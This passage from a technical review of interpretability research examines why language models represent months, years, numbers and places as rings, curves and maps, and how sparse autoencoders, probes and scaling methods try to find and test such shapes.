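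Feuerstein and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They divided well-known cities into three stretches, from Manhattan east to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific back to Manhattan. They measured how well their method recovered the order of the cities in each stretch using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 when equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. The score was 0.79 for the Atlantic stretch, 0.45 for Eurasia and 0.85 for the Pacific.

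A single straight axis for longitude would fail on the Pacific stretch. It would put Los Angeles farther from Tokyo than New York is, and Auckland farther from New York than Tokyo is. This would reverse the order on each side of the ocean and give a τ of about zero at best. The high score counts against a completely flat arrangement, at least in this embedding model. It doesn't show that the cities form a closed loop, because the three stretches would have to join up in one plane and the researchers scored each stretch separately. The text they used for each city also included the name of its country, which may have helped with the order. They say only that the model "may be" capturing a circular longitude, and are still working on a circular version of the method.

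A more direct test would train a probe to output each city's coordinates on a sphere, (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ), where φ is latitude and λ is longitude. Researchers could leave out the cities around the Pacific during training and check whether the probe still places them next to one another.

### Newer models at city scale

Newer chat models can state some locations precisely. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the coordinates of one landmark and found typical errors of only about 270 and 320 metres. This accuracy doesn't require an internal map, because a model could have memorised the coordinates as a string of digits.

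Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They gave each model coordinates in Los Angeles or London, asked it to describe the surroundings, and compared its answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than descriptions picked at random from the listings, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. The researchers also grouped the models' activations into clusters and plotted them on a street map, where the clusters were scattered almost at random.

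Further training on the listings improved the descriptions. Some versions of the models received each location as a continuous vector instead of written digits, and their clusters formed connected areas on the map. These versions were also generally better at describing areas left out of training. Chu and colleagues didn't change any activations to test whether the models use this arrangement.

The poor results before training are consistent with the weak New York map in Llama-2, but Gurnee and Tegmark tested models with place names, while Chu and colleagues used coordinates. A model's activations may encode roughly where Venice Beach is when it reads the name, even if the model can't identify the place from its latitude and longitude.

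## Why do circles, curves and maps form at all?

Rings, curves and maps also appear in models too simple to do calendar arithmetic or find a route through a city. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues trained such embeddings on Wikipedia and found the months on a ring, the years along a rippled curve, and the American states in patterns that follow their geography. They attribute all three to the same property of ordinary text, which is that how often two months, years or places occur together depends mainly on the distance between them.

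### From word counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. (Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.) If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The following number measures how far a pair departs from that:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

It is zero for unrelated words and 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict.

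Training a word2vec-style model is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products match these numbers, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. When the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, the best solution uses the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every word one coordinate. So to predict the shape that the months form, we need the eigenvectors of their part of M.

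In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. By this measure, January and February occur together about as often as June and July or December and January.

### A circle from four seasons

Four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

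| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. A matrix like this has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
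| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

We can check the second pattern by multiplying it by each row. The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern.

The first pattern has the same value for every season, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The next two are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in calendar order around a circle. Their eigenvalues are equal because the sine pattern is the cosine pattern moved one season later, and shifting every season by one leaves the matrix unchanged. Equal eigenvalues give both axes the same scale, so the seasons lie on a circle rather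 than an ellipse.

The last pattern raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The circle of twelve months bends the same way in the Wikipedia embeddings. This bending would also explain why the rings in Mistral 7B rise and fall along a third dimension.

For any number of evenly spaced items on a cycle, the eigenvectors are again sine and cosine waves, with one, two, three or more full cycles around the ring. Symmetry alone doesn't determine which wave comes first. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbours only 0.2, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the circular pair only 0.5. The leading component would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. The circle comes first because similarity falls with distance. For months in Wikipedia, the fall is roughly exponential, and the wave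 with n cycles then has amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the similarity falls. Faster waves always have smaller amplitudes.

### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't come in equal pairs. The slowest wave rises from the earliest years to the latest. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse. The two form an arch when plotted against each other, and the faster, weaker waves add ripples in further dimensions. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has such ripples.

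Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings for 1700 to 2020. The two matched well except for kinks around the World Wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the gap between two years alone no longer determines how often they occur together.

The waves also explain why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A probe can add waves together to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. On an evenly spaced ring, a probe can explain 61% of the variation in position using the slowest pair of waves, 76% using the two slowest pairs and 83% using the three slowest. Under the theory, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many components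 for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components were enough to put places roughly in order, while exact coordinates needed many more.

For the map, Karkada and colleagues built a similarity matrix using only the distances between the centres of the 48 contiguous American states, then computed its eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, and in Gemma they first discarded a component that separated states with two-token names from the rest. Still, the Wikipedia result shows that a model can acquire a rough map without seeing coordinates, because texts that mention one state tend to mention its neighbours.

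The proofs cover only word embeddings. Gemma's activations for months and years also resemble the predicted shapes, but nobody has trained a large language model on text with altered statistics to see whether its ring changes.

### A ring without the month pairs

Month embeddings can form a ring even without statistics on how often months occur together, as in "between March and April". Karkada and colleagues set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a ring in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the original values. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the co-occurrence matrix rather than the text. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often months occur with other words.

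Those other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. Suppose the time of year, t, affects many words, so that word i has the probability

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero and tᵢ is the word's own season. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves then grow with the number of seasonal words. The edit changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in M, too few to disturb the leading waves. Compression is essential here: with one dimension per word, the embeddings would reproduce the edited entries and the months would look unrelated.

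Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't tied to a season, did not restore it.

### When overlap helps

Superposition can also produce rings when features are correlated. In the original toy models, such as the one that formed a pentagon, features mostly occurred independently. Elhage and colleagues noticed that correlated features sometimes merged, and took this as a hint of "PCA-like behavior".

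Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, followed up with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia articles, and trained a network to compress this list into far fewer numbers and rebuild it. The rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other words. In the usual account of superposition, the sum is noise. But if "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, an overlap between their vectors lets the presence of one support the other. When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

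Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours this arrangement. Representing 10,000 words separately at full strength requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires about 1,000.

The ring depends on a shortage of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues generated twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied the number of dimensions the network had. With fewer than six, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each its own perpendicular direction. The ring of months on real text also broke down as the network grew, although Roman numerals kept their order for longer.

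Word embeddings, by contrast, would keep their ring even with unlimited dimensions if the month pairs were left in, because their dot products have to match the co-occurrence statistics, whereas Prieto and colleagues' network only has to rebuild each word. Language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next token, so it is hard to say how much of their geometry depends on having too few dimensions.

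A shape can also arise without any correlations in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once. The network still learned a map, because the task required coordinates. A linear probe located cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. Removing the activation directions that encode the map cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%.

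Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the way its items occur together in the data. This test separates their two examples, but it is less helpful for months in a language model, because months occur together in a cyclic pattern and a model might also need their order for some tasks.

### Distance along the curve

If text statistics determine which values lie close together, distances along a curve should carry information about the concept. Modell and colleagues show that they do when, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two activations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity g(d²) are √(2 − 2g(d²)) apart, which is about √(−2g′(0)) · d for small d. Each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to a small step in the concept, so the length of the curve between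 two values is proportional to the distance between those values. The straight-line distance between the activations of far-apart values may be unrelated to the distance between the values.

They tested this on the 365 dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model. Distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance on the calendar. The match for colours was weaker. For the text embeddings, the method worked only after they reduced the vectors to a few components, although the discarded components often showed clear structure too.

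The years in GPT-2 were in the right order but did not fit an evenly spaced timeline, because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues instead used the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the even one had failed, so it needs confirmation in other models. If it holds, the assumption that only the interval between two years matters is too simple for GPT-2.

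### Periodic numbers that a probe can't read

Text statistics can also produce a pattern that looks like a number system but is useless for telling numbers apart. *Convergent Evolution* applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in many kinds of model and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one. The helix formula also uses these periods. The same peaks appeared in the raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text.

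The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and altered the numbers or the context in different ways. The table shows the probe's score for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
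| One number per sequence | 45 |
| Contexts of two tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The Fourier peaks remained after every change. A peak at period 10 means only that the average vector depends on the last digit. If numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely enough in the directions that separate these averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can tell them apart.

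The architecture and optimiser also affected how well a probe could read the remainders. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer, yet its probe score was at chance. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer added its output to a running sum, made the remainders readable. Changing the transformer's optimiser from Muon to AdamW lowered its score from 85 to 72.

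In models trained only on addition, the tokeniser determined whether probes could read remainders. When it split nine-digit numbers into groups of three digits, the model had to compute each group of the answer modulo 1,000. Probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000, were then nearly perfect. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the task had no modular step, and the probes stayed near chance. The number base also mattered, since training in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

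Being able to read remainders from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses them. The closest test was further training on long addition. The model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from the original text, so the remainders may not explain the difference.

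### Horseshoes in Congress and waves in genes

Statisticians found these shapes in data long before language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analysed the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives using multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between items. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

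To explain this, they placed imaginary legislators at even intervals on a line from left to right and let each bill divide the line at a random point. Two legislators then disagree in proportion to the distance between them. If similarity falls exponentially with this distance, the two leading components are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

where x runs from 0 to 1 along the line. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. The legislators do have an order, but nothing in this model of voting is curved. Diaconis and colleagues cite earlier horseshoes in archaeology, ecology and psychology, some from around 1970. The derivation is close to the one for years in Wikipedia.

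The same effect misled geneticists about human history. From the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human gene frequencies and drew each component as a map. The maps showed gradients and waves, which they interpreted as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that PCA produces such waves whenever genetic similarity declines with distance, whether or not a particular migration took place. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) later proposed a version of PCA that corrects for this local similarity. Novembre and Stephens credit a colleague with noticing the connection to Lissajous figures, the looping curves that two sine waves trace when plotted against each other, which Karkada and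 colleagues also found in the embeddings of years.

A clean ring or arch in a language model is good evidence that similarity between activations follows the order of the concept, but weak evidence that the model uses the shape. Running the same PCA on word co-occurrence counts would be a useful control. If the ring also appears there, finding it in a language model adds little evidence that the model calculates with it.

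### When the prompt changes the shape

Training statistics can't be the whole explanation, because language models also adjust their activations to the prompt. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the word "May", which is also a verb, the word's activation was out of place on the month ring in every layer. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers.

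A prompt can even create a new map. Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words to the points of a 4 × 4 grid and gave models a long random walk across it, written as a list of words. The activations gradually took on the layout of the grid. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the models compute co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, since the words for neighbouring points appear next to each other in the walk.

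Models can form this map without being able to use it. Lepori and colleagues later found that models failed when asked which word lies two steps to the right of another. Matsutani and colleagues improved the answers by first showing the models solved examples on other grids, with the words in different places. A linear probe recovered the layout about equally well with and without the examples, but the examples moved it to different directions in activation space. Relative to removing random directions, removing the layout's directions hurt predictions more with the examples than without them. The examples therefore seem to have made the map more useful without making it more accurate.

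When the random walk used the days of the week, the ring in the usual order stayed in the leading components, and the new layout appeared only in weaker ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, got a different result by stating a rule in the prompt, such as "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, …". They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, averaged them for each day, and computed the rank correlation between the distances among the seven averages and the distances on an ideal ring. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.87 for a ring in the stated order and −0.03 for one in the normal order. When the prompt arranged the days in a family tree instead, the ring disappeared and the distances followed the levels of the tree.

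The effect depended on the model and the token. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the normal ring, and Llama 3.1 8B, the source of much of the evidence on weekdays, did not form the new one. In the large Gemma model, the activation at the day's own token still followed the normal order, and the stated order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. The ring from training was therefore still present when the model formed the new one.

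David and Fomin also replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another, and the large models answered with the second day's successor in the stated order. They take this as evidence that the models use the new map. But this swap, like the earlier weekday swaps, would also succeed if the model looked up the second day's successor in the prompt.

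## Can such shapes be found without knowing what to look for?

The weekday ring, the number helix and the place map all represent concepts whose structure people already knew. Engels and colleagues searched without labels, but someone still had to look through thousands of plots and recognise the calendar order in some of them. For a concept with no familiar order, such as how uncertain a text sounds, a person looking through the plots would have no known order to recognise.

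Newer methods need less prior knowledge, but most of what they have found is familiar. The clearest new candidate is a scale of scientific uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has reported testing whether the model uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for searching without labels. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE might handle a curve. Suppose the curve lies in a k-dimensional subspace (k = 2 for a flat ring).

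- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most k dictionary vectors rebuilds every point on the curve. The same vectors are active throughout, and only their weights change.
- **Shattering:** each vector responds to its own stretch of the curve, and hardly any two are active together.
- **Dilution:** several vectors with overlapping stretches are active at each point, and the group as a whole is much larger than k.

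Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The sparse features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku tile their curve this way. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately in all three cases, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one applies.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a curve if its reconstruction error is small, some k of its dictionary vectors span exactly the curve's subspace, and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. The proof replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing vectors. The similarity condition is also strict. The limit is 1/3 for a flat ring and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, and vectors closely spaced around a ring are far more similar than that. The theorem therefore covers only dictionaries that haven't tiled the curve, and it doesn't establish when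 training would produce such a dictionary.

To see what training produces, the researchers first made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, placed in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs that could use between 3 and 25 vectors at a time. For each shape, they kept only the n most useful vectors and measured how much of the shape's variation these could rebuild, which they call restricted R². A score near 1 when n equals k indicates capture. The SAEs captured shapes best with about four active vectors. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared vectors, and with more, the SAEs diluted the shapes.

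They repeated the measurement on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE designs and nine concepts: colours, temperature, age, places, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. On average, the score kept rising well beyond k vectors before it levelled off, which indicates dilution. For years, most SAEs had some vectors that responded to a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Anyone who inspected only one of these vectors might see a detector for years ending in 7, for example, and could easily miss the timeline.

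Individual vectors also matched poorly from one SAE to another. But the SAEs' responses to points on a particular curve agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared them. The curve seems more stable than the vectors any one SAE uses to cover it.

### Do common curves crowd out rare features?

Vectors that an SAE spends on a common curve are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget of N vectors among features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ vectors, the SAE minimises

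Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature after n vectors. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one vector. On a curve, each extra vector may help a little more.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the SAE uses n vectors for it. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, its total number of vectors. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many vectors would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million vectors found 3 million features.

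Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble. But on shapes that vary in strength, as real rings do, the loss levelled off at about two vectors per dimension, one for each sign. By contrast, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the standard training objective favours extra vectors inside a feature's subspace over a basis alone.

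Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Vectors packed tightly along a curve should have nearly identical neighbours. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 vectors had such a neighbour, but in the SAE the researchers examined more closely, the neighbour was never active. They leave the question open. The dilution in Llama 3.1 8B shows that SAEs use more vectors than a curve's dimensions require, but nobody has measured whether SAEs miss rarer features as a result.

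### Reassembling the pieces

If an SAE has split a curve into pieces, researchers can try to work out which vectors belong together. Similar direction is a poor guide, so Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which vectors are active at the same time:

1. For each activation, record every vector i as active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1).
2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets: p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ). The number hᵢ accounts for how often vector i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between i and j that remains after accounting for all the other vectors.
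3. Sort the vectors into groups with strong links, whether positive or negative.
4. Run PCA on each group's activity and keep the groups in which a few components dominate.

Negative links matter because of shattering. A vector for Tuesday and a vector for Friday are almost never active together, and this strong mutual exclusion suggests they belong to the same concept. Dilution produces both positive and negative links, which makes the groups harder to separate. Two distinct concepts that often occur in the same texts could also end up in one group.

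In one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a scale of scientific uncertainty, which follows how much measurement error and imprecision there is in a text. Bhalla and colleagues steered the model along several of the familiar curves but don't report steering it along this one. They describe this kind of regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution", to be used until researchers have tools that look for curves directly.

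Such tools are starting to appear. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, a model of this type explained only about 55% of the variation in activations, compared with more than 85% for the SAEs they analysed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) develops block-sparse featurizers for curved concepts in vision.

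### Scoring a list of candidate shapes

A researcher who has labels but doesn't know the shape can test several. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this with a method they call SMDS:

1. Choose a candidate shape and write down the distance it implies between every pair of labels. If the dates of a year run from 0 to 1, a line gives |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and a circle gives 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the shorter way round the year.
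2. Convert these distances into ideal coordinates Y. If D contains the squared distances and H is the matrix that subtracts averages, the coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of −½HDH, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to Y by ridge regression.
4. On examples left out of the fit, compute the stress: S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ². Here dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance, and zero is a perfect fit.
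5. Repeat for each shape and layer, and choose the shape with the lowest stress.

The list had seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and separate clusters. As with Kumar and colleagues' comparison of six shapes for arithmetic, this method can only identify shapes that are on the list.

The prompts described three people doing something at different times and asked, for example, who did it first. In models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the best fit was generally a circle for dates and a logarithmic line for durations. The durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, so the logarithmic fit may come from the data. When the dates stayed the same but the question became who acted in a certain season, the best fit at the last token changed from a circle to clusters.

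The best-fitting shape often won by only a small margin. For dates in Llama 3.1 8B, the circle scored 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04 on the measure Tiblias and colleagues report, −log S, where higher is better. The scores were this close even though a semicircle puts New Year's Eve as far as possible from New Year's Day. Under cross-validation, the best shape often couldn't be distinguished statistically from the next few. The researchers separated these shapes by resampling the data 500 times, but with that many resamples even a tiny difference can become statistically significant.

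Shuffling the labels is a better safeguard. In Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the circle's score for dates from about 1.93 to 1.00. But for times of day at the last token, it cut the score only from 1.21 to 0.99, and in Qwen2.5 3B from 1.04 to 0.98. The circle still ranked first there, although Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge finding no well-organised shape. A shape can therefore rank first even when there is hardly any structure to find.

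SMDS also failed when the question was whether someone acted in a warm or a cold month, because there were only two labels and two points fit almost any shape. Six of the seven shapes got the same score, and the circle scored zero because its formula places the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

To test whether Llama 3.2 3B uses the subspaces that SMDS had found in it, the researchers added noise to them. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses information in the subspace, but not whether it uses the shape. Several models in the study had clear shapes and still answered no better than chance.

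The method also compares flat and round world maps. In prompts about where people live, city activations in three models fitted a sphere better than a plane, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. But the fit used known coordinates from around the world, and a linear transformation can build a sphere out of regional features, so it is unclear whether the models themselves place the two sides of the Pacific next to each other.

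### Learning the shape from labels

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the list of shapes and keeps the labels. An ordinary probe predicts a quantity that the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell's Manifold Probe instead finds out which functions of the year a linear probe can predict well:

1. Find a smooth function f of the label z, and a linear reading w·x + b of the activation x, that agree as closely as possible. The fit minimises Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂J(f), where J(f) penalises sharp bends. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the trivial answer f = 0.
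2. Repeat for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.
3. For each function fₖ, regress the activations on fₖ(z) to find the direction uₖ that carries it.
4. Combine the results into a curve or surface: φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

On an ideal weekday ring, the method's first two functions would be a cosine and a sine, even though nobody had told it to look for a circle. Modell proves that, given complete knowledge of how labels and activations are distributed, the method recovers the true shape if the rest of the activation is added to that shape and is independent of the label. Independence rarely holds exactly. For example, a song's genre depends on its release year, so part of an apparent timeline could be a representation of genre.

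Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama-2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of release dates for 29,503 songs, films and books and coordinates for 17,381 American places. Half of each set was test data. The function of time that was easiest to read from the activations was close to the year. After the time functions were rotated so that each was large for as few dates as possible, they separated the decades.

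For places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After the same rotation, many of the 32 functions picked out individual states. The rotation favours local patterns, but it had no information about state borders. This supports the suspicion that the model's map of the United States consists partly of which state each place is in.

Modell then used the time curve to steer the model, adding αφ(z) for a target year z at the last token of a title before the model completed a prompt about the release date. Across 1,400 works, the completions shifted towards the target years. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and absent from about layer 20 onwards. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s.

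However, the experiment used α = 100, while the curve's natural size corresponds to α = 1. Such a large push is weak evidence about the model's ordinary computation. Modell also didn't compare the curve with a straight line, so the experiment doesn't show that the curve's bends matter. For large models, the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples, or a preliminary PCA that could discard part of the shape.

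### How many new shapes have survived a test?

The methods differ in what researchers must know beforehand, and in what would expose a false shape.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Check against a false shape | Confirmed by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering SAE vectors by direction (Engels and colleagues) | No labels, but someone has to recognise the plot | Separability and mixture scores | Planes of the weekday and month rings |
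| Grouping SAE vectors by joint activity (Bhalla and colleagues) | No labels, but someone has to interpret the group | A few components must dominate | No new shape |
| SMDS (Tiblias and colleagues) | Labels and a list of shapes | Held-out examples and shuffled labels | Subspaces for familiar concepts |
| Manifold Probe (Modell) | Labels | Held-out examples | Steering by release year, with a very large push |

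None of these methods has yet found a shape for an unfamiliar concept that an intervention then confirmed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) perhaps came closest. It looked for simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) in clusters of SAE features. All eight clusters that passed a check on the meaning of their corners had positive steering scores, but null clusters, included as a control, scored about as well as most of them. Only one real cluster had both a positive steering score and a significant advantage in predicting from positions within the simplex.

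Steering can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the exact shape. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating a concept in activations. It tested each by pushing activations towards points sampled from the result, then judging whether the model's text was about the concept and covered its range. Flat subspaces with their own centre worked better than single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the centre rather than the directions. Curves did about as well as the best methods on days and years, but the curve-fitting method needs ordered values, so it couldn't handle animals, countries, vehicles or plants. No method consistently beat prompting the model.

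Researchers can also start by choosing a model behaviour to explain, as Gurnee and colleagues did with line breaking. They didn't need to know what shape to expect, and the behaviour gave them an immediate way to test whether the model used what they found.

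## Do these shapes refute the claim that features are linear?

The weekday ring and the number helix refute the narrow claim that a model represents every feature along a single direction. The ring is compatible with a broader claim, that features combine by addition and grow or shrink by scaling, but the helix fits only part of that claim. The place map fits even the narrow claim well.

All of these claims are called the "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors, so it matters which claim they assume.

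### Several claims under one name

Elhage and colleagues expected features to be directions partly because a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. Their account of linear representation contains three claims that can come apart:

- **One direction:** each feature is a single direction, and the position along it gives the feature's value.
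- **Adding and scaling:** an activation is the sum of its features' contributions, and a more intense feature makes a proportionally larger contribution.
- **Linear reading:** a linear map can recover the feature from the activation.

Any of these claims can be about all features or only some. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all features, but Lee and colleagues point out that a claim about some features is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state whether the claim concerns what the activations contain or what the model uses.

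*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that a model linearly represents a concept with two values, such as male and female. The subspace meaning is that the differences "woman" − "man" and "queen" − "king" point in the same direction. The measurement meaning is that a linear probe can predict the concept's value. The intervention meaning is that adding a vector changes that value without changing unrelated concepts.

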